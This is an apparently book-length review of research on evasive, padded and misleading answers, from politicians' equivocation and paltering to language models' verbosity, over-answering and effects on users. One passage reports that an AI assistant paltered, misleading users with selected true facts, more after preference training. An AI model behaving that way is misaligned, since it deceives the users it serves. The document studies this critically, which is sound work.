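Most of the vocabulary for evasion comes from political interviews. The psychologist Peter Bull counts a response as a reply only if it gives the information requested, and as a non-reply if it gives none of it. Some responses fall in between, such as one that answers half of a question. In 33 televised interviews, the British party leaders Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock, John Major and Paddy Ashdown replied to an average of 46% of questions. People who aren't politicians reply to 70–89%, according to figures from Bull repeated in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026).

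In 1993, Bull and his colleague Kate Mayer published a study of how politicians avoid answering questions. The types they identified include ignoring the question, attacking the question or the interviewer, declining to answer, giving an incomplete reply, making a political point, and claiming to have answered already. The list has since grown to 43 techniques in Bull's *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (2025). Making a political point was by far the most common technique in interviews with Thatcher, Kinnock and Major. It was also the most common when Theresa May took questions in Parliament as prime minister, according to LSE's *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May*.

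These types differ in how easily the audience can spot them. When a politician equivocates overtly, by declining to answer, everyone can see that the question is still open, but covert techniques hide this. Bull and Strawson, in *Can't answer?*, studied 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions and found that May replied to 11% of the questions from the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn. She equivocated mainly in covert ways, ignoring questions, modifying them, or implying that she had already dealt with them. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 46% from interviews, since a party leader in Parliament asks questions partly to score points.

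The sociologist Steven Clayman drew a similar line between overt and covert resistance in *Answers and evasions* (2001), using more than 100 British and American news interviews. In his account, speakers who resist openly try to limit the damage, while those who resist covertly try to make their resistance less noticeable. He also looked at how listeners recognize an answer. Most answers start with the minimum, such as "Yes, I will", and then elaborate, but others are less direct. A politician who was asked about the attractions of making unemployed people work for their benefits first attacked the existing system, then rejected cutting benefits, and reached the proposal only in his fourth sentence. His reply as a whole was an answer, but listeners couldn't be sure of that until he reached the proposal.

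Interviewers don't always wait to find out whether a reply will answer the question. When one asked Pat Buchanan, President Reagan's communications director, why colleagues were leaking unflattering stories about him, Buchanan began with leaks during Reagan's first term. The interviewer interrupted to point out that Buchanan hadn't been there then. Buchanan may have been leading up to an answer, but the interviewer evidently suspected that he wasn't.

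Clayman found that speakers often signal that they are answering by reusing words from the question. This is useful when the answer is real, but an evasive speaker can easily do the same to sound responsive.

Clayman and Bull disagree about who decides what counts as evasion. Bull applies a fixed definition, whereas Clayman reserves the word for replies that the people in the interview treat as inadequate. This avoids accusing someone of evasion when the interviewer was satisfied. But Clayman points out that an interviewer may recognize a dodge and let it pass to keep the interview moving. The test based on Ada's beliefs is closer to Bull's approach, since it can detect a non-answer that nobody complained about.

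### Labeled answers from presidents

To study evasion computationally, Thomas and colleagues introduced a data set in 2024 of 3,445 question-answer pairs from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They used ChatGPT to split questions with several parts. Three trained annotators checked the splits and gave each answer one of nine labels, which fall into three groups. The replies below to "When does the library close today?" are invented.

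| Group | Label | Example | Does it change Ada's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "At five" | yes |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "I'd get there before five" | yes |
| Ambivalent | General | "Earlier than usual" | somewhat |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Not as late as eight" | somewhat |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Lovely weather for a walk" | no |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "What matters is that we kept it open" | no |
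| Clear non-reply | Declining | "I can't discuss that" | no |
| Clear non-reply | Ignorance | "I don't know" | no |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Which branch?" | no |

The last column shows why the groups don't match the test. About 60% of the presidents' answers are ambivalent, but that group includes both non-answers and hints or half-answers that an attentive listener could use. The share of disguised non-answers is the sum of dodging and deflection.

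Ștefan and Nisioi (2026), in *PolERo*, applied the same labels to 3,574 answers from five Romanian presidents. One president was asked whether forests are a matter of national security, and replied that they are a matter of "national spirit" and that he was confident of changing things for the better. The annotators labeled this a deflection. The reply echoes the question but replaces "security", the key word, with "spirit". Direct answers made up 55% of the Romanian set, but that doesn't show that Romanian presidents are more forthcoming than American ones, because Ștefan and Nisioi discarded questions with several parts, while the American set split them up and kept them. They also found that general, partial and deflecting replies tended to be substantially longer than direct ones, so length is a poor sign that a question has been answered.

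Annotators find some of the labels hard to apply. Fleiss's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. In the American set, kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.43 for telling general replies from implicit ones. In the Romanian set, deflection had the lowest agreement, at 0.36.

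In the latest competition on the American data, teams built systems to label 237 new pairs. The organizers scored the systems by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A system loses points on a label when it misses replies that deserve the label or gives it to replies that don't, and every label counts equally, no matter how rare it is.

| Task | Best system | Second | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among three groups | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
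| Choose among nine labels | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The same team, TeleAI, won both tasks by prompting a language model in several stages. Its system first chose one of the nine labels and then looked up the group, rather than choosing among the three groups directly. This suggests that identifying how a reply falls short is easier than judging whether it is clear. The nine-label score is still modest, even though the organizers accepted a label if any annotator had chosen it. GPT-5.4, which Ștefan and Nisioi prompted with a few worked examples, scored 0.63 on an earlier American test set and 0.67 on the Romanian one. Some of the remaining errors may be cases where people would also disagree.

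### Which dodges listeners miss

Annotators have time to compare a question and its answer side by side, but someone listening to a debate has to remember the question while the speaker talks. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four studies of how often listeners lose track of the question.

People watched or heard a mock political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. The question was about health care for some of them and illegal drug use for others. They then picked the topic of the question from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some had trouble identifying it, although 94% of a separate group who only read the answer matched it to health care.

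| Study | People | Recalled the question after a real answer | Recalled it after the dodge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 85% | 45% |
| 2 | 243 | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | 275 | 84% | 67% |
| 4, question not on screen | 288 in both versions | 85% | 39% |
| 4, question on screen | | 95% | 88% |

After the dodge in the first study, 40% of listeners thought the question had been about health care, the topic of the answer. When the researchers told listeners to check whether the speakers answered, 69% recalled the drug question, compared with 39% of those given no special instructions. Among those told to think about whether they liked the speaker, 25% recalled it, which wasn't significantly lower than 39%. Rogers and Norton conclude that listeners normally focus on forming an impression of the speaker.

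The dodge worked much less well when the question and answer were on very different topics. In the second study, some people heard a question about the War on Terror before the same answer on health care, and 70% of them recalled the question. They also liked and trusted the speaker less, rating him 2.75 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.46 after the real answer and 3.28 after the dodge on drugs. The last two ratings weren't significantly different, so the subtler dodge did little or no harm to his rating.

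In the third study, one version of the speaker answered the health care question with the same words but added pauses and "um"s. Listeners rated him 2.78, well below the 3.24 for the fluent speaker who dodged the drug question. A politician who is unprepared for a question may therefore do better to answer a related one smoothly.

Keeping the question on screen during the answer raised recall from 39% to 88%, but part of that increase comes from how Rogers and Norton measured detection. They count a dodge as detected if the listener can recall the question, and text on the screen helps people recall it whether or not they compare it with the answer. In the second study, listeners who recalled the drug question didn't rate the speaker any lower than those who had forgotten it. Some who remembered the question may not have noticed, or not minded, that he hadn't answered it.

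Chatbot users can see their question above the reply and know what they wanted from it, so they should miss fewer dodges than a debate audience. Rogers and Norton tested only onlookers, however, not the people who asked the questions.

### What models write when they are unsure

People who don't know an answer sometimes talk at length without giving one. Language models do something similar, which Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions whose reference answers were at most three words long, and told them to reply as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They counted any reply of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) as verbose.

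The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o; Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash; Llama 3 in two sizes; Gemma 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2; and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates below may not hold for current models.

All 14 models wrote verbose replies on all five data sets. Llama 3 70B was verbose least often, in 14% of cases on average, while GPT-4o was verbose in 29%. Zhang and colleagues sorted verbose replies that weren't fully correct into five types. A model might be vague, such as when one gave the size of a data set as "It is very large" instead of 3,029. It might repeat the question, or list several candidates so that one might be right. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the answer was bunny costumes. The other two types are unrequested detail and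 needless formatting.

To compare accuracy, the researchers used recall, here the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply. These are averages over the 14 models:

| Data set | What the questions are about | Concise | Verbose | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | research papers | 62.8% | 42.4% | 20.3 |
| LongBench | facts spread over several texts | 50.5% | 41.9% | 8.7 |
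| NarrativeQA | books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% | 9.4 |
| NQ30 | one fact in the middle of 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% | 9.3 |
| MMLU | exam questions, with the options as hints | 65.8% | 53.1% | 12.7 |

Verbose replies scored an average of 12 points lower than concise ones, and the largest gap was 28 points, for Llama 3 70B on Qasper. They did worse even though recall tends to favor longer replies, which have more chances to include the right words. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was 9 points more accurate on NarrativeQA when it was verbose. Stronger models had a smaller relative gap on two of the long-text data sets, but not on NQ30 or MMLU.

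None of this shows that the extra words caused the errors. A hard question could make a model both wordier and less accurate, and cutting its reply to three words wouldn't supply the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues favor this kind of explanation. In the four models whose uncertainty they measured, uncertainty rose with reply length. They also found that a confident model gave an informative first word a clearly higher probability than the alternatives, while an unsure model spread probability more evenly and tended to pick a safe opening, such as a word from the question. That opening wasn't a complete reply, so the model had to keep going.

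Some replies that are verbose in this sense still answer the question. When asked which plant group has more species, Dracula or Pistacia, one model replied "Pistacia has more species", which is a complete but false answer. Even "It closes at five" would be too long under the three-token rule. "It is very large" is much closer to a non-answer, since someone who wanted to know the size of the data set learns almost nothing from it.

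Verbose replies were more often wrong, so the researchers had GPT-4o answer the question again whenever Mistral 7B gave one. This cut the share of verbose replies on Qasper from 64% to 17%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone.

### Evasion with and without intent

Politicians have good reasons to dodge questions. Ji (2008) says hostile interview questions create an "avoidance-avoidance conflict", in which every direct reply would hurt the speaker but they can't stay silent. During the 1992 campaign, after Al Gore had struggled with questions about abortion, his media adviser told him, "Don't be afraid to turn their questions," and gave him the topic to turn to.

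A model can produce the same kind of reply without trying to evade the question. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a flat probability distribution over the first word is enough to cause it. The Reddit user who misread the question about the "huge" calculator made an innocent mistake, but still answered a neighboring question, as the debater did. In all these cases the asker knows no more about what they asked than before, and the test gives the same result because it depends only on the asker's beliefs.

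The labels for presidents' answers don't require a judgment about intent either, so an evaluator could also apply them to a model's replies. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating the labels as evidence that a politician is dishonest.

Intent does matter for what the asker should conclude and do next. Clayman notes that an audience that notices a dodge is likely to suspect the speaker of hiding something. When a model gives a vague reply, that suspicion would often be misplaced, because the model more likely doesn't have the answer. Pressing the expert witness worked because he knew about the rejected testimony, but pressing a model that doesn't have the library's closing time may only turn a vague reply into a confident guess. Ada would do better to ask the model for its source or ring the library.

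## How can true but unneeded statements mislead a reader?

A non-answer tells Ada nothing about closing time, but other replies leave her worse off than before she asked, even though every sentence in them is true. She may draw a false conclusion from one sentence, give too little weight to another, trust the whole reply too much, or pick the wrong item from a list. The evidence for the first two problems comes mostly from studies of negotiations, mock trials and judgments about other people, so applying it to chatbots takes some guesswork. Studies of the last two used replies from language models, but participants conversed with a model in only one of them.

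### True statements that imply something false

Suppose Ada asks, "Is the library open this evening?" and is told, "It's usually open until eight on Thursdays." That is true, but this Thursday it closes at five. Following Grice's maxim of relation, Ada assumes that the usual hours are relevant to her question. They are relevant only if today is a usual Thursday, so she assumes that too, sets out at half past five and finds the library closed.

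If the answerer knew about the early closing and wanted her to miss it, they were paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines this as actively using truthful statements to create a false impression. It differs from ordinary lying because the statements are true, and from lying by omission because the palterer does more than keep quiet. The paper's opening example is President Clinton's statement in 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, which was true in the present tense because the relationship had ended months earlier.

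In one of their experiments, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, but not that it had commercial plans for this site. The researchers prompted the students to ask about commercial development. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

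| Buyer's reply | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and no difference between the two was statistically significant. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Debate audiences often miss a dodge because they lose track of the question, but these sellers had asked it themselves and stood to earn more from a higher price. Evidently, people can know what they asked and still be misled by a reply that seems to answer it. The sellers already knew that the firm built housing, which helped the palter work. The experiment had no group whose buyer said nothing about the plans, so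 it doesn't show how many sellers would have made the same mistake anyway.

In a second experiment, 98 pairs of participants negotiated by typing in an online chat, which is closer to a chatbot user's situation. When the researchers told buyers to palter, 83% of sellers wrongly believed that the plan was residential, compared with 38% when they told buyers to answer honestly. The 38% is high partly because only 51% of the buyers in the honest group told the truth, while 20% paltered without being told to.

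After the sellers learned the truth, those whose buyers had been told to palter (mislead with true statements) rated the buyers' honesty 2.8 out of 7, while the buyers rated their own 5.0. The buyers could say that what they typed was true, but the sellers cared about what they had been led to believe. Someone who fact-checked such a reply sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong.

Paltering also seems less ethical when it answers a direct question. In another experiment, people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and describing how smoothly it drove. They rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked whether the engine had problems, and at 3.4 if the buyer had assumed it did.

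Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of her co-authors say she helped collect only a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

A language model can also palter, which means giving a misleading selection of true facts, whether or not it intends to deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked for paltering, unverified claims, weasel words and empty rhetoric in an AI assistant's replies, and used a linear regression to estimate how much each reduced the benefit to the user. Before the developers trained the model on human preferences, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm. After the training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled,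 making it the most harmful of the four.

### Irrelevant details that weaken relevant ones

A detail that points to no conclusion can still mislead readers by making a useful clue seem weaker. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, after a 1981 paper by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley. They asked people to predict someone's behavior from a group the person belonged to. When they added details unrelated to the behavior, people relied less on group membership and made less extreme predictions.

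An older experiment by Shanteau (1975) makes the error easy to measure. In box A, 70% of the beads were white and 30% were red, and in box B it was the other way round. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each one back, while people estimated the probability that it was box A. The first two beads were white. After that came a white and a red, and then another white and another red. If the boxes start out equally likely, we can work out the correct probability at each step:

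| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability of box A | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 61% |

Each white bead multiplies the odds on box A by 7/3 and each red one multiplies them by 3/7, so a white and a red together leave the odds unchanged. People were too cautious after the first two beads, and four more beads that together carried no information made them even more cautious. They may have averaged the evidence when they should have accumulated it. A white and a red alone suggest a probability of 50%, so including them lowers the average.

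Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, propose a different explanation. When a researcher tells you something about a person or a product, you assume that it matters and look for a way to use it. In their study, positive or negative information about a product had less influence on people's judgments when irrelevant information came with it. The effect disappeared among the half of participants who were warned that some of the information might not be relevant. Igou and Bless concluded that dilution comes in part from the rules of everyday conversation.

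An experiment on a related error fits this explanation. In *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, 44 German students read irrelevant details about a person, along with statistics they should have relied on instead. They relied more on the details when a psychologist had supposedly written them than when a computer had supposedly picked them at random.

In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), Kemmelmeier reanalyzed Igou and Bless's data and found at best weak support for their explanation. He found no support for it in his own experiment with 224 people or in his meta-analysis of the available studies. In his experiment, dilution appeared only among people with a strong personal need for structure. Igou defended the original conclusion in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and pointed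 out limitations of Kemmelmeier's alternative.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to settle the matter by attributing information to witnesses rather than the researcher. Participants read about a murder trial in Paris and estimated the probability that the defendant, Siem, had assaulted the victim. They then read that Siem had threatened the victim several times, and half also read that he walked with long strides and liked brightly colored clothes. Some participants got all this from witnesses, and others got it as additional information with no source. The table gives the average change in their estimates, in percentage points, for the 185 people included in the analysis.

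| Source | Threats only | Threats, walk and clothes |
|---|---|---|
| None given | +9.3 | +4.8 |
| Witnesses | +7.4 | −1.4 |

The details about Siem's walk and clothes weakened the evidence even when they came from a witness rather than the researcher. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence against the conversational explanation. But jurors might also expect testimony to matter, since somebody presumably called the witness for a reason. The witness was also unreliable, which may have made the whole case look weaker.

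In a second study, 100 people estimated how convinced a jury would be. Their estimates fell from 72% to 64% when an unreliable witness added the irrelevant details to a reliable witness's account of the threats. The estimates didn't fall when the witnesses swapped roles, but hearing about the threats from an unreliable witness had made people less inclined to expect a guilty verdict, so there was little for the details to dilute.

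The conversational explanation fits the bead experiment least well, because the beads were picked at random and nobody was trying to make a point. Readers' assumption that what they're told is relevant may account for some of the dilution in other experiments, but probably not all of it.

It also matters which details are added. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the details in the 1981 experiments made the person seem less typical of the group. By changing how typical the details were, they could make dilution disappear or reverse. The effect has held up in recent work. McHugh and Igou, in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, ran four studies with 2,535 people in total and found that irrelevant details made judgments of both good and bad people less extreme, though the result was more robust for bad people.

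Suppose a chatbot tells Ada that the library is short-staffed today, and she estimates a 70% chance that it will close at five. The chatbot then mentions a new carpet and a display of old maps. If these details lower her estimate below 40%, the point at which going now stops being worthwhile, she will wait until 5:30 and find the library closed. The same details would mislead her much less if the chatbot said "It closes at five", because she would have nothing to estimate.

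Warning Ada that parts of the reply may not matter might help if she is looking for the point of the carpet, but it may do little if she is averaging. Leaving the carpet out would work under either explanation. A chatbot's reply probably affects readers more like the psychologist's description than the computer's random selection, since it reads as if someone had chosen each sentence to suit the question. But none of these experiments used chatbots, and experienced users may have learned to expect padding, which would make them less likely to look for a point in every sentence.

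### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Someone who can't check an answer may judge it by how much explanation comes with it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. They read answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, or from GPT-4o to trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without being able to ask the model anything.

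In the main experiment on length, 179 of these people saw three kinds of explanation. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest kind, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a level of certainty, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The evidence for a difference between long and short explanations was strong (Bayes factor 25). Grice had suspected that too many assurances could instead make a hearer doubt the speaker.

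Greater confidence would be reasonable if the long explanations had also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, which moderately favors the view that there was no difference, so the long explanations raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

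The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to the reliability of their answers than their default explanations were. The probabilities gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while another group of 122 people, who read the explanations, scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

These explanations weren't necessarily padding, since they gave reasons that an expert might have used to catch mistakes, but most of the participants weren't experts. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. Current models make fewer mistakes, so a trusting reader will be wrong less often, but that doesn't help the reader spot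 the remaining mistakes.

### Explanations and caveats that help

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain each answer sounded, and found that a few words could make a large difference to people's confidence in it. People were least confident when the model wrote "I am not sure", and more confident when it wrote "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that chose its wording honestly, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

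However, they didn't choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. They could tell from the caveats when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to improve on its answers. Outside an experiment, someone in doubt can look elsewhere. If a chatbot tells Ada, "It closes at five, but I'm going by last year's timetable," the second half is useful because it gives her a reason to ring the library.

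A moderate amount of explanation may also help people notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 working professionals GPT-5's analyses of 15 critical-thinking problems. In seven of the analyses, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one but left the reasoning unchanged. They grouped the analyses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long. According to their statistical model, participants had a 54% chance of catching the error in a medium-length analysis, compared with 25% in a short one and 31% in a long one. Participants accepted correct conclusions 71–81% of the time, depending on length.

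One possible reason is that readers need enough reasoning to see that the conclusion doesn't follow, but not so much that they start to skim. The evidence is thin, because there were only seven wrong replies across the three lengths. One or two unusually easy problems could have produced the peak at the middle length, and the three estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap. All the replies were also fairly short for a chatbot, so we can't infer much about replies of several hundred words.

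### The right item among the alternatives

People did converse with models in a randomized trial of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written scenarios to treat as their own problems, such as a 20-year-old student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant searching the internet or relying on what they knew.

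All three models did very well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario directly. When the scenario went through a participant instead, much of that knowledge was missing from the final answer. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
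| Mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop has a lot to do with what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

The second drop happened after the model had already mentioned a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking blindly from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgment added very little. In two of the 30 conversations, the model made the problem worse by adding wrong suggestions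 to its correct ones when the user supplied more details.

People who used their usual methods instead of a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose correctly what to do, and only about 43% of the choices across all groups were correct.

The trial can't show that shorter lists would have helped, because the researchers didn't vary the number of suggestions. A model given only half of the symptoms has good reason to name several conditions, because naming just one might often leave out the right one. The wrong suggestions were relevant, since each could have been the answer. But a list of possibilities is useful only to someone who can choose among them. Adding a sentence on which condition is most urgent, or which symptom would rule one out, could make that choice easier even though it would lengthen the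 reply.

Bean and colleagues collected the conversations between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. They also reran the trial with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

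## How often do language models over-answer, and what does brevity cost?

In the medical trial, models named several conditions, which was partly justified because users often left out some of their symptoms. Extra material is harder to justify when a question is complete and has a short answer. Several recent studies have measured how much extra material models produce in such cases. Others have tested whether telling models to be brief makes their answers worse.

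### Model answers next to accepted ones

Hardware engineers who describe circuits in languages such as Verilog and VHDL often ask questions on Stack Overflow, a forum where the asker can mark one reply as the accepted answer. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 6,246 of these questions and sampled 363. They gave each sampled question to one of four models, chosen at random (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5), without any instructions about length.

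Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience then compared the model's answer with the accepted one. They counted an answer as redundant if the part that addressed the question contained repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions. They counted it as padded if it included background, summaries or other text that the question didn't call for.

| Engineers' judgment | Accepted answer | Model's answer |
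|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Padded | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Easier to read (6.6% were ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers found most of the models' answers redundant or padded, but still tended to find them easier to read than the forum answers. Both can be true, because a long answer with headings and complete sentences can be pleasant to read, and forum volunteers may put little effort into presentation.

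The questionnaire showed which answer came from a model, so engineers who expected chatbots to be wordy may have been quicker to flag the model's answers, though that seems unlikely to explain a twelve- to fifteenfold difference. Only one engineer judged each question, but when a second person rechecked some of them, the two agreed 91.5% of the time. The comparison also favors the human answers because the asker had already picked the accepted one, while the model got only one attempt.

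The models offered several solutions, but their answers fully covered the one the asker had accepted in only 50.7% of cases, partly covered it in 41.3% and missed it in 7.7%. Answers that didn't fully cover it could still be right, because a hardware problem can have more than one good solution. The models did worst when asked to write new code and best on conceptual questions. Listing several solutions resembles the models' tendency to cover more interpretations of a question than people do.

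Whether a solution is redundant can depend on what the asker plans to do with it. In one VHDL example, a model's draft gave three solutions to a compile error. One fixed a mismatched name, another fixed a mismatched signal width, and the third was a block of code with both fixes. Hu and colleagues' software removed the block because it added nothing new. An engineer who wanted to understand the error would lose nothing, but one who wanted working code to paste might have preferred the block to the other two.

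### Questions that need only a few words

People can reasonably disagree about how much explanation a compile error needs. To avoid such disagreements, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses 304 prompts for which almost anyone would accept a very short reply. The prompts are 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single command or line of code, and 60 unclear inputs, such as "help" or "42".

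For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", and for an unclear input it is usually a short request for clarification. They cut each answer down until removing anything more would have spoiled it, and rewrote or dropped prompts when they kept disagreeing about the minimum. If $L_i$ is the length of a model's reply to prompt $i$ in characters, and $B_i$ is the length of the minimal answer, the model's excess is

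$$\max(0, L_i - B_i)$$

They took the median excess for each type of prompt, then averaged the three medians. The leaderboard has 76 entries, some of which are the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. These are a few of them, without the reasoning mode:

| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
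| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

A small excess doesn't mean much. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter", so a median excess of about 50 on factual questions is what a model would get by answering in one plain sentence. "Paris is the capital of France." has an excess of 26, and OpenAI's guidelines give that reply as an example of good behavior. Excesses in the hundreds of characters matter more. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking whether the user had a question.

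GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average of all. But newer models weren't consistently wordier. Among the 57 entries with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess was only 0.21. Developers can also change this behavior quickly, since GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 come from the same company and the later one's average is less than a twentieth of the earlier one's. Turning on reasoning made little difference for GPT-5.2, halved the average for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tripled it for Qwen-Plus. (The count leaves out the reasoning itself wherever the developer reports it separately.)

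Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were correct, because they thought nearly any model could handle such easy prompts. But one of their examples suggests that the extra text is worth checking. Asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then claimed, wrongly, that Pluto has a larger diameter than Mercury, even though it gave Pluto's diameter as 2,377 km.

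These results don't measure how often people encounter padding in everyday use. The researchers chose prompts where brevity is best and sent them to the models without the background instructions that chat apps usually add. They tested models available up to December 2025 and maintain a live leaderboard for later ones. OpenAI's update to reduce overly long replies came after these tests, in May 2026.

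### What the extra text contains

Character counts don't distinguish useful extra material from useless material. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) sorts the contents of replies into six kinds. Two of the researchers marked the text of each kind in 500 replies from ten models to mostly factual questions. The examples below are invented replies to "When does the library close today?"

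| Kind of content | Share of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | 42% | "At five" |
| Additional helpful information | 21% | "Tomorrow it's open until eight" |
| Explanation | 11.5% | "It's Thursday, and Thursday hours end at five" |
| Conversational remarks | 5% | "I hope that helps!" |
| Redundant information | about 2% | "So, in short, five o'clock" |
| Irrelevant information | 18% | "Some libraries lend board games" |

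More than half of the text was not part of the answer, but some askers will need extra details such as tomorrow's hours. Only the last three kinds, about a quarter of the text, would be padding for nearly every reader, though some people like a polite closing line.

The irrelevant share is probably out of date. Much of it came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 models, which often went off topic, and all ten models whose replies the researchers sorted are from 2024 or earlier. Another pattern may still hold. Older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 mostly gave the minimal answer, while newer ones such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 added more information and explanation. As models improve, the padding may consist less of obvious rambling and more of sensible material that a particular asker doesn't need. Such material is much harder to identify as padding for an evaluator who doesn't know the asker's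 purpose.

In about 19% of the replies, the minimal answer wasn't at the beginning, usually because the model had opened with a conversational remark. A program that cut replies off after the first sentence would sometimes remove the answer.

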